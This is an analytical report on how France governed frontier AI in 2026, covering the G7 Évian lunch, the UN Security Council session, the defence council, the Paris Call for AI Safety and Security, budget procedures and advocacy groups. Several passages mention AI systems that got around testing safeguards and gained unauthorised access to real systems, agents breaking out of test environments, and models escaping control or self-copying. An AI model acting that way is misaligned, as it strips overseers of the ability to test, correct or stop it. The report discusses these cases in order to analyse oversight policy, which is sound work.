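Members can now initiate AI rules slightly more easily because the President's supporters can no longer vote down a bill by themselves. But their loss of the majority did not give members more time on the agenda or loosen Article 40's limits on spending. Neither of the two members' bills that got furthest deals with the safety of frontier models. A bill on that subject would also have to fit around the EU's AI Act, which would leave members less room than the senators had on evidence in copyright cases.

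A minority government also has the advantage that it can delay decisions that do not need a vote, while members have to work within the parliamentary calendar. Legislative work is due to end in February 2027, ahead of the presidential election. If deputies pass the committee's compromise on copyright before then, the bill will still have to return to the Senate, because the text will differ from the one senators approved.

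## AI as a national security matter, June to December 2026

While the copyright and cybersecurity bills awaited debate in the Assembly, Emmanuel Macron took up frontier AI in settings where he did not need a parliamentary vote. Within six months, frontier AI was on the agenda of the G7, the UN Security Council and France's defence council, and the Élysée had issued an international declaration about it. The Prime Minister then changed how ministries should spend their digital budgets, also without a vote.

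### Évian and the American restrictions

France held the G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, and on the last day Macron hosted a working lunch on AI for the leaders. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. SecurityWeek also listed Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of five smaller companies: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

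An American decision overshadowed the lunch. On 12 June Anthropic had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a Trump administration directive barring foreign nationals from using them. According to *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic did not think the possible security problem the government had flagged justified such a step. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, so it can help people defend computer systems or attack them. Other governments now had to consider defending their own systems without it.

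Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of these models, but called the restriction a "strictly nationalist" reaction. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters story in Japan Today, reported his commercial argument that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models for cyberdefence. Macron wanted national agencies to start by cooperating on security. He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed.

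The leaders did not settle the scheme at Évian. Macron expected progress within weeks, but it came slowly, and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Altman told the leaders that democratic governments should decide how AI is governed: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He wanted an international forum to agree on testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. A company loses little by asking for rules that governments may take years to write, but his request was specific. Three months later, over twenty leaders made a similar one.

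Two days after the lunch, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest. *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026) reported that the ministry can now use exceptional procurement procedures under EU law, which Vautrin expected to cut some timelines from months to weeks. The ministry defined military AI as AI built into systems that can use or suppress force. These systems will face stricter security requirements throughout their lifetime, and AMIAD, the armed forces' AI agency, will oversee the policy. Vautrin said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The designation does not cover civilian frontier models.

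### The Security Council and a call France did not sign

France held the rotating monthly presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026, which allowed it to organise debates on subjects of its choice. On 23 September the Council heard from the heads of the main AI developers, including Altman and Amodei. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that capabilities nobody had anticipated were appearing in frontier models, according to Clubic.

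The Security Council had discussed AI before, first in 2023 under the British presidency. The French session carried more weight because the developers' chief executives attended, but a briefing creates no obligations. The Council would need to pass a resolution to create them, and the United States or China could veto it.

Two days earlier, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway had launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the Paris Call later cited. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. One such incident involved the AI platform Hugging Face in July (Laurence, *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?*).

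The Finnish and Norwegian leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Finnish President personally favoured a body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

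Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Spain and Canada, backed the text at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that France, Britain, the United States and China were missing, and that the text was not binding. It is unclear why France stayed out. The government may have wanted to remain uncommitted while France presided over the Security Council, or to prepare a text of its own, but only the timing supports either explanation.

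### How the defence council works

On 14 October, Macron devoted a meeting of the Defence and National Security Council to AI. The Élysée described AI as a strategic field, like space and nuclear technology, that raised major questions of national security and sovereignty. According to Clubic, participants were to examine the risks to public bodies and companies and then set France's priorities at home and in Europe.

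The council's legal basis is Article 15 of the constitution, and the Defence Code adds the details. The full council consists of the President, the Prime Minister and the ministers for defence, the interior, the economy, the budget and foreign affairs. The President can also call in other ministers when a subject concerns them, invite outside experts, or meet with a smaller group. The minister for AI therefore has no automatic seat. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, Vautrin and the chief of the defence staff, General Fabien Mandon, were due to attend the October meeting.

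The SGDSN, the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, works with the ministries to prepare the council's meetings. Afterwards it draws up the list of decisions, notifies the ministries concerned and checks that they carry them out. This procedure gives the council much of its force. Its decisions are instructions from the top of the state that officials have to follow, but they don't change the law for anyone outside the administration, such as AI developers.

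The Defence Code's list of subjects for the council includes deterrence, intelligence, economic security and the response to major crises, but not AI. The government wrote most of that list in 2009, long before ministers treated AI as a separate security question. The list also consists mainly of state tasks, while AI is a technology that affects several of them. A cyberattack with AI tools on the electricity grid could be a major crisis, and dependence on American models is a matter of economic security. The Élysée relied on the general heading of national security. Adding AI to the list would require only a decree, because the list is in the regulatory part of the code.

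The government keeps the council's discussions secret under the rules that protect national defence. Officials who reveal classified information risk seven years in prison and a fine of 100,000 euros. Clubic's account of the October meeting, published the next day, mentioned no decision. The meeting had long been planned, so it was not a reaction to the attack three days earlier in which hackers raised the temperature in supermarket refrigerators to 50°C. Later events are weak evidence of what the council decided. The Paris Call and the Prime Minister's new spending priorities both followed within six weeks and fit the announced agenda, but either could already have been in preparation.

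### Governing through the defence council

Macron has used the defence council, or meetings modelled on it, for much more than military matters. He held "ecological defence councils" from 2019 and a meeting on energy supplies in 2022. During the Covid-19 pandemic he convened the council almost every week, and opponents on the left and right complained that a handful of people were deciding in secret on restrictions for the whole country.

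Their main objection was about accountability. Deputies can question ministers, but the President does not answer to them, and ministers can refuse to discuss what was said in the council. A committee of inquiry cannot overcome this, because the 1958 ordinance on Parliament's working methods does not let it demand secret documents about defence, foreign affairs or state security. A delegation of four deputies and four senators may see some classified material, but its job is to oversee the intelligence services.

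The choice of people at a meeting can also affect what they decide. Military and intelligence officials and a few senior ministers will probably concentrate on hostile states, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers. There may be nobody present whose job is to ask whether a model could escape its developer's control without an attack, or how new security rules would affect civil liberties.

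Defenders of the practice say the council brings together the people who decide and those who have to act, so the President can settle in an hour what ministries might argue over for weeks. They also point out that it does not replace ordinary procedures. During the pandemic, the government still had to ask Parliament for emergency powers and publish its restrictions as decrees, which people could challenge in court.

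Secrecy is easy to defend for a weakness in a government network or a confidential report on what an American model can do, but harder to defend for France's priorities in Europe, which were also on the October agenda. Ministers have to argue for those priorities in negotiations with 26 other governments, and deputies could debate them without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The Élysée could have published the policy and kept only the technical part secret.

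### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Macron's next meeting on AI was much more public. On 9 November, as the annual Paris Peace Forum opened, about fifty people joined him at the Élysée or by video link. They included political leaders, company executives and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone. It cites earlier texts and meetings, including the companies' promises at the Seoul summit, the Évian lunch, the Security Council session and the Finnish-Norwegian Call. It says participants agreed on the need for predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation standards and quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and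 verification.

The most detailed commitments are about evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers are to set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the tests will give special attention to loss of control and to misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways the people responsible for it cannot correct or stop.

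The signatories plan to build on the work of the international network of AI institutes. They also promised to publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and in one public repository. This would make models easier to compare, because developers currently describe their tests in different ways. But the most worrying results, such as a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, are the most likely to count as sensitive and might never be published.

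The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study a mechanism for international cooperation. A developer that sees its agents break out of a test environment could then warn others whose systems have the same weakness. Companies may hesitate to report incidents that could damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit, so a voluntary system will probably miss some of the worst cases.

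For that reason, the promise on whistleblowers could be important. Governments plan to open secure, confidential channels for people to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer may know about a danger that breaks no rule. The new channels could cover that case too. France would probably have to change its whistleblower statute to protect such an engineer from dismissal.

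Developers of advanced models also promised to set up ways of interrupting their systems. A company that runs a model on its own or rented servers can cut off a user, stop an agent or withdraw the model. It cannot do this with a model whose weights it has published, because anyone who downloaded a copy can keep running it. Mistral and Black Forest Labs have both published model weights, and Hugging Face distributes thousands of such models. For these companies, the commitment makes most sense as a reason to test models carefully before release.

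The President has the least power to fulfil the commitment on liability, because Parliament or the EU would have to write the rules. Policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, so that victims are protected and companies know what they are liable for. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it.

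The table compares the Paris Call with the text that Finland and Norway launched in September.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Backers at launch | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Six states and ten companies |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with enough access for evaluators | A common framework, and help from developers for qualified independent experts |
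| International body | Explore one that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | Study a specific cooperation mechanism |
| Shutdown mechanisms, whistleblowers and liability | Not mentioned | Commitments on all three |

The Paris Call covers more subjects, but its wording on testing and on a new institution is weaker, possibly because the companies had to agree to it. Governments had told developers what to do in September, but in November the developers made the promises themselves.

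### Who signed and who did not

Six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies that also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, also supports the text.

The list of signatories differs from the list of participants. More companies signed than the seven that attended by the Élysée's count. The heads of state or government of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, but their countries did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta also did not sign.

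All five states that joined France had already backed the September Call, so France was the only newcomer among the governments. Many others that had signed in September, such as Germany and Spain, did not join. Macron also brought in companies, and two of the three leading American developers of frontier models promised in the same text as governments to accept outside evaluation. The Élysée presented this combination as a first, although companies had made separate safety promises at the Seoul summit.

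The absences matter most for incident reporting, which works better when more developers take part. They matter less for basic testing in Europe, because the AI Act's duties apply to Google and Meta whether or not they sign. Both companies had sent senior people to the Évian lunch, so a lack of contact with Macron does not explain why they stayed out of the declaration.

Britain and Japan showed interest in the technical work. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and wanted to make AI a priority of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to supervising models. Both governments could cooperate on tests through the network of institutes without signing anything in Paris.

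### The complaint that the Call lacks teeth

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc's article pointed out the lack of shared risk limits. These limits would state in advance what developers must not release, such as a model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, and how to measure whether a model has reached that point.

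Without such limits, a bad test result has no agreed consequence. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to each set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. One developer can therefore publish an alarming evaluation, judge its safeguards sufficient and release the model, while a competitor with the same result holds its model back. The Paris Call leaves the decision to release a model with the companies.

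BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration's commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China. Libnanews noted that the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or penalties.

The Élysée does not appear to have answered CeSIA directly. The closest it came to a reply was an interview Macron gave to the newspaper Les Echos, published on the day of the meeting. He said France would support European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He described the current work as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. On this view, the Call is a first step, and governments need tests they all trust before they can agree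 on a limit.

That is a fair reason to start with evaluation, but it does not explain why the signatories set no date for discussing limits. Shared limits alone would not have made the Call enforceable, because a company could ignore a voluntary limit as easily as a voluntary test, but they would have made it much easier for outsiders to see when a company had broken its commitment.

The Call is also easy for companies to accept because it does not include a commitment to slow down. Altman and Amodei had called in 2026 for slower development, but Mistral had not joined them. According to AFP, Mistral saw those calls as a tactic to protect the Americans' lead, but it could still sign a text on testing and incident reports.

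OpenAI and Anthropic also supported a separate charter on children and generative AI, which appeared the next day. Boursorama's *IA générative : une charte pour protéger les plus jeunes* (2026) described it as non-binding. Its signatories promised a high level of safety and privacy by default and products suited to children's stages of development. Macron told Les Echos that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before making models available to children. That goes further than the Paris Call does for dangerous capabilities in general.

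### The Prime Minister's meeting of 19 November

Ten days after the Paris Call, Lecornu went to the SGDSN with five ministers, including economy minister Roland Lescure and AI minister Anne Le Hénanff. The heads of the SGDSN, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the state's digital directorate joined them. The meeting dealt with a series of cyberattacks and breakdowns that had affected companies and public bodies, most recently a subsidiary of La Poste. By then, French authorities had attributed the refrigerator attack to Iran.

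Lecornu called the cyber threat serious and unprecedented, and saw no sign that it would ease. According to Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”*, he blamed hostile states, criminals and activists, and said AI was making their attacks faster and more numerous. He said attackers were now committing sabotage as well as stealing data, and compared the sabotage to that of the Cold War.

The main result was the decision to put protection ahead of new digital services. Lecornu said ministries had long been tempted to do the opposite, and he described the new discipline for them as much tougher than what the government had considered six months earlier. The decision was also a sharp shift from his message in August, when he had praised France's change of scale in AI. Başhoruz (2026) reported in *Lecornu dresse le bilan d’un an d’action en faveur de l’intelligence artificielle* that Lecornu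 planned a public health assistant and a platform for access to public data. Such projects could be delayed if their ministries have to pay for security first.

The government announced little new money. Lescure outlined how it would use the 200 million euros promised in April, which his ministry divided up on 4 December. The AI tools are meant to find weaknesses, detect attacks and help organisations respond. The government also planned to extend "Gigawatt", an operation that strengthens cybersecurity at energy companies, to medium-sized operators, and to continue developing 17Cyber, an online service for victims.

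The state was postponing some AI services for the public while paying for others that protect its networks. Companies that sell attack detection therefore gained from the change, but those that hoped to sell assistants to ministries may have to wait.

### Faster adoption at the same time

On 13 November, four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin. President Macron wrote afterwards that there was no time to lose and that Europe should invest more, decide faster and give its own companies their first big contracts, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). He announced a meeting in Paris on 2 December with the Dutch Prime Minister and the heads of European technology companies. In early December he again called for faster adoption of AI.

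The President's call for faster adoption and the Prime Minister's call for security first are compatible in principle. The Paris Call presents safety as the foundation for wider use, and a company is more likely to install an AI system it trusts. In practice, the two goals compete for the same officials' time and, inside the state, for the same money. A ministry has good reason to follow the Prime Minister, because his services settle its budget. Lecornu's instruction has no such effect on companies, which remain free to adopt AI as fast as they like.

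### Which of these steps bind anyone

The table shows the legal effect of each step.

| Date (2026) | Step | Who acted | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Joint statement at Évian | G7 leaders | Nobody in law; it gives officials work to do |
| 19 June | Defence AI as an essential security interest | The armed forces minister | The ministry's buyers and, through contracts, its suppliers |
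| 23 September | Security Council session | France, as the Council's president | Nobody |
| 14 October | Defence council on AI | The President | Ministries, for any decisions it took |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | Nobody in law |
| 19 November | Protection before new digital services | The Prime Minister | Ministries and the services under them |
| 4 December | Division of the 200 million euros | The economy ministry | The state and the recipients, once they sign contracts |

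The steps with legal force are all either orders from the executive to its own services or conditions in its contracts. None of them requires a developer to test a frontier model or to stop one. Even the signatories of the Paris Call could withdraw from it without breaking the law.

EU consumer law may be one exception. It treats a company's advertising as misleading if the company says it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm commitment in that code, provided others can verify the breach. This rule might apply to a developer that used the Paris Call in its marketing but had no shutdown mechanism at all. Most of the other commitments, such as strengthening early warnings, are probably too vague for the rule to apply.

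Political pressure can still work where the law does not. OpenAI and Anthropic need the goodwill of governments that buy their products and regulate them, and refusing to let independent experts test a model would now contradict a public promise. This pressure depends on someone checking, a task that would fall largely to INESIA and its foreign counterparts. The reports on the Call mention no new staff or money for them.

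The President needs the European Union to adopt binding rules on frontier models, as he acknowledged when he promised to support European regulation. Germany and Spain, which signed the September text but were not among the first signatories in Paris, would have a say in any change to the AI Act, as would every government that had just voted to delay part of it.

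## Who decides what AI safety groups ask for

French campaign groups want more than the signatories of the Paris Call promised, including compulsory tests and outright bans. The President can grant little of this alone. The Prime Minister matters most on requests for money, the President on requests for an international agreement, and the EU institutions on requests for most duties on developers.

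### The groups and their access

CeSIA, the Paris non-profit that criticised the Paris Call's lack of enforcement, began with teaching. According to its launch announcement, it created ML4Good, a training camp that has run about a dozen times around the world. It also teaches accredited courses on AI safety at the École normale supérieure and on a master's programme. By spring 2026 it was recruiting a head of policy analysis.

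Pause IA, a volunteer association, asks for more drastic measures. It wants developers to stop training the most advanced models until the conditions for real control exist, according to ChannelNews' *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7 des risques* (2026). It had found the official statements on AI safety at the Évian summit very disappointing but welcomed the leaders' lunch with company heads. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that Pause IA called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand an international treaty.

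SaferAI, another Paris non-profit, does more technical work. It grades AI companies on how they manage risk and helps write standards for the AI Act. Two think tanks with wider interests, Institut Montaigne and Renaissance Numérique, have also made requests about AI safety.

It is hard to find out who pays for this work. French associations must publish their accounts only if they receive more than 153,000 euros a year in public subsidies or in tax-deductible gifts, and the accounts don't have to name individual donors. Institut Montaigne gets most of its funding from company contributions.

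CeSIA's best-documented link to people near the executive is with the Paris Peace Forum, whose annual meeting opened on the day of the Paris Call. In May 2026 the two organisations consulted public-interest researchers on AI safety and cybersecurity through their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026). They sent a separate questionnaire to research funders. The Forum's founder, Justin Vaïsse, was also on the programme of a round table for policymakers and diplomats that Sciences Po and CeSIA organised.

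Civil society representatives attended the Élysée meeting of 9 November, according to ABC Color, and some organisations signed the Call, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Neither report names them. The May consultation and the November Call covered related subjects, but no document shows that CeSIA or Pause IA changed the Call's text.

In its press file *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the government promised to involve the whole of society, including workers and unions, in drawing up AI regulation. More than 40 experts had asked for something similar before the Paris summit, in Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025).

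### Five requests

CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a 2026 newsletter about its opinion poll, lists four of the requests below: "international red lines", "mandatory independent audits", "mandatory incident reporting" and stronger legal liability for AI providers. The request for more public evaluation comes from Institut Montaigne, which proposes a French authority that would "évaluer rigoureusement" (rigorously evaluate) the most advanced AI.

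| Request | Who drafts | Who decides | Who can block it | Legal instrument | When it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money for public evaluation | The SGDSN and the DGE | The Prime Minister | The budget minister; Parliament, by rejecting the credits | The annual finance act, or a France 2030 decision for a single project | Spring to July for the following year; France 2030 at any time |
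| Compulsory independent testing of frontier models | The European Commission; the DGE for France's position | EU governments and the European Parliament | Either of them; France only with allies | An amendment to the AI Act, or a stricter code of practice | When the Commission proposes an amendment or reviews the code |
| International red lines | The foreign ministry and the President's diplomatic advisers | The President, with other leaders | Any major power that stays out; Parliament, if a treaty needs its approval | A declaration or a treaty | Summits and UN meetings |
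| Incident reporting | The Commission for AI models; ANSSI and the SGDSN for cyber incidents | EU lawmakers; the French Parliament, then the Prime Minister | Either house can delay the Resilience bill | The AI Act; the Resilience bill and its decrees | The bill's joint committee, then the drafting of the decrees |
| Liability for large-scale harm | The Commission and the justice ministry | EU lawmakers, then the French Parliament | EU governments; a majority in the Assembly | The EU product liability directive and a French statute | When France puts the directive into national law |

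The minister for AI does not have the final say on any of the five requests, but she can raise a request with other ministers and argue for it when ministers meet.

### An evaluation budget, step by step

The government announced no funding figure for INESIA at its launch, as Europe 1's *Sommet de l'IA : le gouvernement créé un institut pour surveiller les risques* reported, and the institute relies on its members' budgets. If a group asked for ten million euros a year and fifty evaluators for INESIA, the money would in practice have to go to one of those members. ANSSI is the simplest choice, because its parent body, the SGDSN, also helps steer INESIA.

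The SGDSN is funded under "coordination of security and defence", an item in programme 129 of the state budget. The senators Cadic and Vallet put this item at 431 million euros for 2026, up from 406 million, in *Un budget 2026 en hausse face aux cyberattaques et menaces hybrides*. Ten million euros would be about 2 per cent of the total but 40 per cent of that year's increase, and cybersecurity and foreign interference also compete for new money.

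The SGDSN would make its case in the spring, when government departments negotiate the next year's spending with the Budget Directorate. The directorate works for the budget minister and looks for savings. If it refuses, the SGDSN can take the dispute to the Prime Minister, whom it serves. The Prime Minister then sets spending ceilings, usually in letters sent in the summer. After that, any money for evaluators has to come from other spending under the same ceiling.

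Even with ten million euros, the SGDSN could not hire anyone without permission to create posts. The finance act caps the number of state employees in each ministry and the staff costs in each programme. Managers can move money out of the staff budget but not into it. If the Prime Minister approved the money without the posts, the SGDSN could pay outside laboratories for tests, but it could not build a permanent team.

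Parliament receives the budget in early October. Under Article 40, a deputy who wanted to add the ten million would have to take it from another programme in the same mission. INESIA's members are funded from several missions. Inria's grant, for example, comes from the research mission, so a deputy could not use spare research money to pay for evaluators at the SGDSN.

The Senate has still found a way to apply pressure. Its foreign affairs and defence committee opposed the 2025 credits for the whole mission to support later amendments giving more money to programme 129. Most of that money was for VIGINUM, the unit that tracks foreign interference, according to the Senate. The committee said it was not abandoning the usual consensus on national security. The 2025 allocation was still too small, and the government had to top it up during the year. Senators could use the same method for AI evaluation,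 which needs much less money than most of what they examine.

Even after the budget vote, the government can cancel up to 1.5 per cent of the year's appropriations by decree. It cancelled 10 billion euros this way in February 2024. A small new team that has signed few contracts is easy to cut.

By early December 2026, most of these steps were over for the 2027 budget, and the main remaining chance to influence it was the text that Lecornu might put to the Assembly under Article 49.3. For the 2028 budget, a group would need to persuade the SGDSN by the spring of 2027 and the Prime Minister's budget advisers before the summer. The Prime Minister could also fund a project from France 2030 at any time, but that money ends with the project.

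The request would also meet opposition from people who think France already supervises AI more than it invests in it. When the government launched INESIA, the political scientist Benjamin Morel told Europe 1 that France regulates but funds little, and that it was sending the wrong signal. The complaint applies poorly to evaluation, since testing a model does not restrict it and the results could help French companies choose what to buy. But ministers who hear the complaint often may prefer to announce funding for companies.

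### Compulsory testing

The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but they can do much of the testing themselves. The "mandatory independent audits" that CeSIA asks for would remove that option. France could not easily require such audits by national law without conflicting with the Act, so the request has to be made at EU level.

Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the Act. France's position on an amendment would start at the DGE, so a group that wants compulsory audits would have to begin with a department whose job includes helping French AI companies grow. Mistral's access during the 2023 negotiations suggests that the company would have made its case there before the group did.

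The code of practice is easier to change than the Act. The Council does not vote on it, and the AI Office is expected to review it at least every two years, so a review is likely by mid-2027. Researchers and campaigners helped draft the first version, so a group with technical expertise could make its case in the drafting process without persuading any French minister.

CeSIA has doubts about relying on the Commission. Its *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticises the Commission's simplification plans because they would let AI providers decide for themselves that their systems are exempt. Its newsletter on the poll adds that the Commission has been slow to penalise digital platforms and might not stand up to Washington over AI. These are good reasons to ask for more inspectors at the AI Office, but weaker reasons to ask for a French law, because French authorities would face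 the same American pressure with a smaller market behind them.

Al Bayan noted that the list of participants on 9 November included no official representative of the European Union. The companies Macron had gathered were willing to accept voluntary tests, but the EU was the institution that could make them compulsory.

### Red lines

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments agree never to allow, such as a system copying itself without permission. In an online vote published by Renaissance Numérique (2025) after the Paris summit, legally binding red lines came first among civil society's priorities, with a score of 7.25. Compulsory independent audits came second, with 6.52. Whistleblower protection came fourth, and it is the only one of the three that the Paris Call clearly took up.

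CeSIA helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argues that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, according to its website. Some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit, an organiser commented under the forum post *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, but it took them more than seven months.

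The signatories wanted governments to reach an agreement, with ways to enforce it, by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December.

The French government does not appear to have answered the Global Call in public. Its closest statement came a year later, on 25 September 2026, when Macron called for an international organisation for AI while receiving Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée, as 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reported. He said he did not want a few people to control the best models and decide for all humanity, and he did not want advances in AI to lead to a loss of control.

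That is support for an institution rather than for bans. France had not joined the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call four days earlier, and the Paris Call contains no red lines. The speech also does not show that CeSIA persuaded anyone, since the government's own AI Commission had proposed a world organisation in March 2024, eighteen months before the Global Call.

The President matters most for this request. His diplomatic advisers and the foreign ministry can draft a declaration, and he can sign it without a vote. He will lose one opportunity when France's G7 presidency ends on 31 December 2026, but the UN plans another session of its dialogue on AI governance in New York in 2027. The EU offers a less visible route to rules that bind companies. The AI Act already bans some practices, and the Commission must consider each year whether to change the list.

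### Incident reports and liability

Incident reporting is further along than the other requests, but two separate sets of rules cover it. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Resilience bill would require organisations in critical sectors to report cyber incidents to ANSSI.

Neither set of rules deals well with near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but is stopped before it does any damage. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, and no French organisation would have suffered an attack to report. Yet other developers could learn a lot from these cases. The Paris Call asks for common standards for assessing and reporting serious incidents, as ABC Color reported, and those standards could include near misses without a new law. For cyber incidents, a group should raise near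 misses with ANSSI and the SGDSN while they prepare the decrees that will follow the Resilience bill.

Liability depends much more on Parliament. After the November meeting, Macron said everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including "holding those who develop models accountable", according to The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security*. The justice ministry would draft the necessary statute.

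France must put a 2024 EU directive on defective products into national law by 9 December 2026, which gives it an opportunity to act. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the developer was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume part of what they must prove. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data.

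The directive would do little for many victims of a large cyberattack. The attack on refrigerators in October hit around 700 shops, according to The Tribune. If the hackers had used a defective AI model, most of the losses would have fallen on businesses, and the directive does not cover property used only for work. France cannot make the directive's rules stricter, because they set the same level of protection for the whole EU. But Parliament could write a separate rule for developers who were at fault. The justice ministry is the place to ask for one, and deputies could add it to a suitable bill.

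### The CeSIA poll

The polling company OpinionWay surveyed French people for CeSIA, which published the results in the weeks before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. According to CeSIA, 8 per cent wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

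CeSIA's newsletter does not give the sample size, the interview dates or the wording of the questions. It also omits the answers of half the respondents, who may have preferred the present pace, wanted to slow down slightly or had no opinion. CeSIA wrote that accelerated development unites everyone against it, but someone content with the present pace is not necessarily worried about AI.

The choice of answers matters too. About 62 per cent thought AI should put "safety, rights and ethics" first, against 21 per cent for "performance and innovation". The first answer combines three popular aims without mentioning any drawback. A professional polling company can draw a sound sample whoever pays for it, but the client usually decides what to ask and which results to publish. CeSIA's poll is decent evidence that regulation would not be unpopular, but it does not show that anyone would change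 their vote over it.

A poll by Public First for the news outlet Politico is a useful comparison because no campaign group commissioned it. Public First questioned 2,094 adults in France online between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*.

| Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
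| Should development of the most advanced models stop for now? | 48.3% would suspend it | 33.4% would continue |
| Should France accept falling behind in exchange for safer AI? | 42.6% yes | 40.2% no |
| Do AI workers who warn of extinction believe what they say? | 49.2% think they are sincere | 25.4% see marketing |

A pause was supported by 55.8 per cent of people planning to vote for the left-wing alliance, 50.6 per cent of those planning to vote for the President's alliance and 48.4 per cent of those planning to vote for the Rassemblement national. This fits CeSIA's claim that voters of different parties share its concern. But the public was almost evenly divided when the question mentioned a disadvantage to France. The interviews also took place just after the head of Anthropic had called for slower development, when the subject was in the news.

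### What the lobbying register leaves out

Companies have more staff and more occasions to make their case. In 2026 the National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependence heard from Maya Noël, who runs the start-up association France Digitale (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2026). It also heard from Mistral, and Isabelle Rauch, the deputy chairing that hearing, told the company that many hopes rested on it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*).

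Private meetings are harder to trace. The HATVP, the ethics authority, keeps a register meant to inform citizens about contacts between lobbyists and public officials, according to its *Bilan des déclarations d’activités 2024* (2025). The register listed 3,526 organisations at the end of 2025 (HATVP, 2026). The same rules apply to companies and to associations such as CeSIA.

Each organisation must declare its aims, the decisions it wanted to influence, the officials it contacted and the range its spending fell within, according to *La représentation d'intérêts en France*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. An entry can therefore show that an AI company lobbied the economy minister's staff on public purchasing, and roughly what it spent on lobbying that year.

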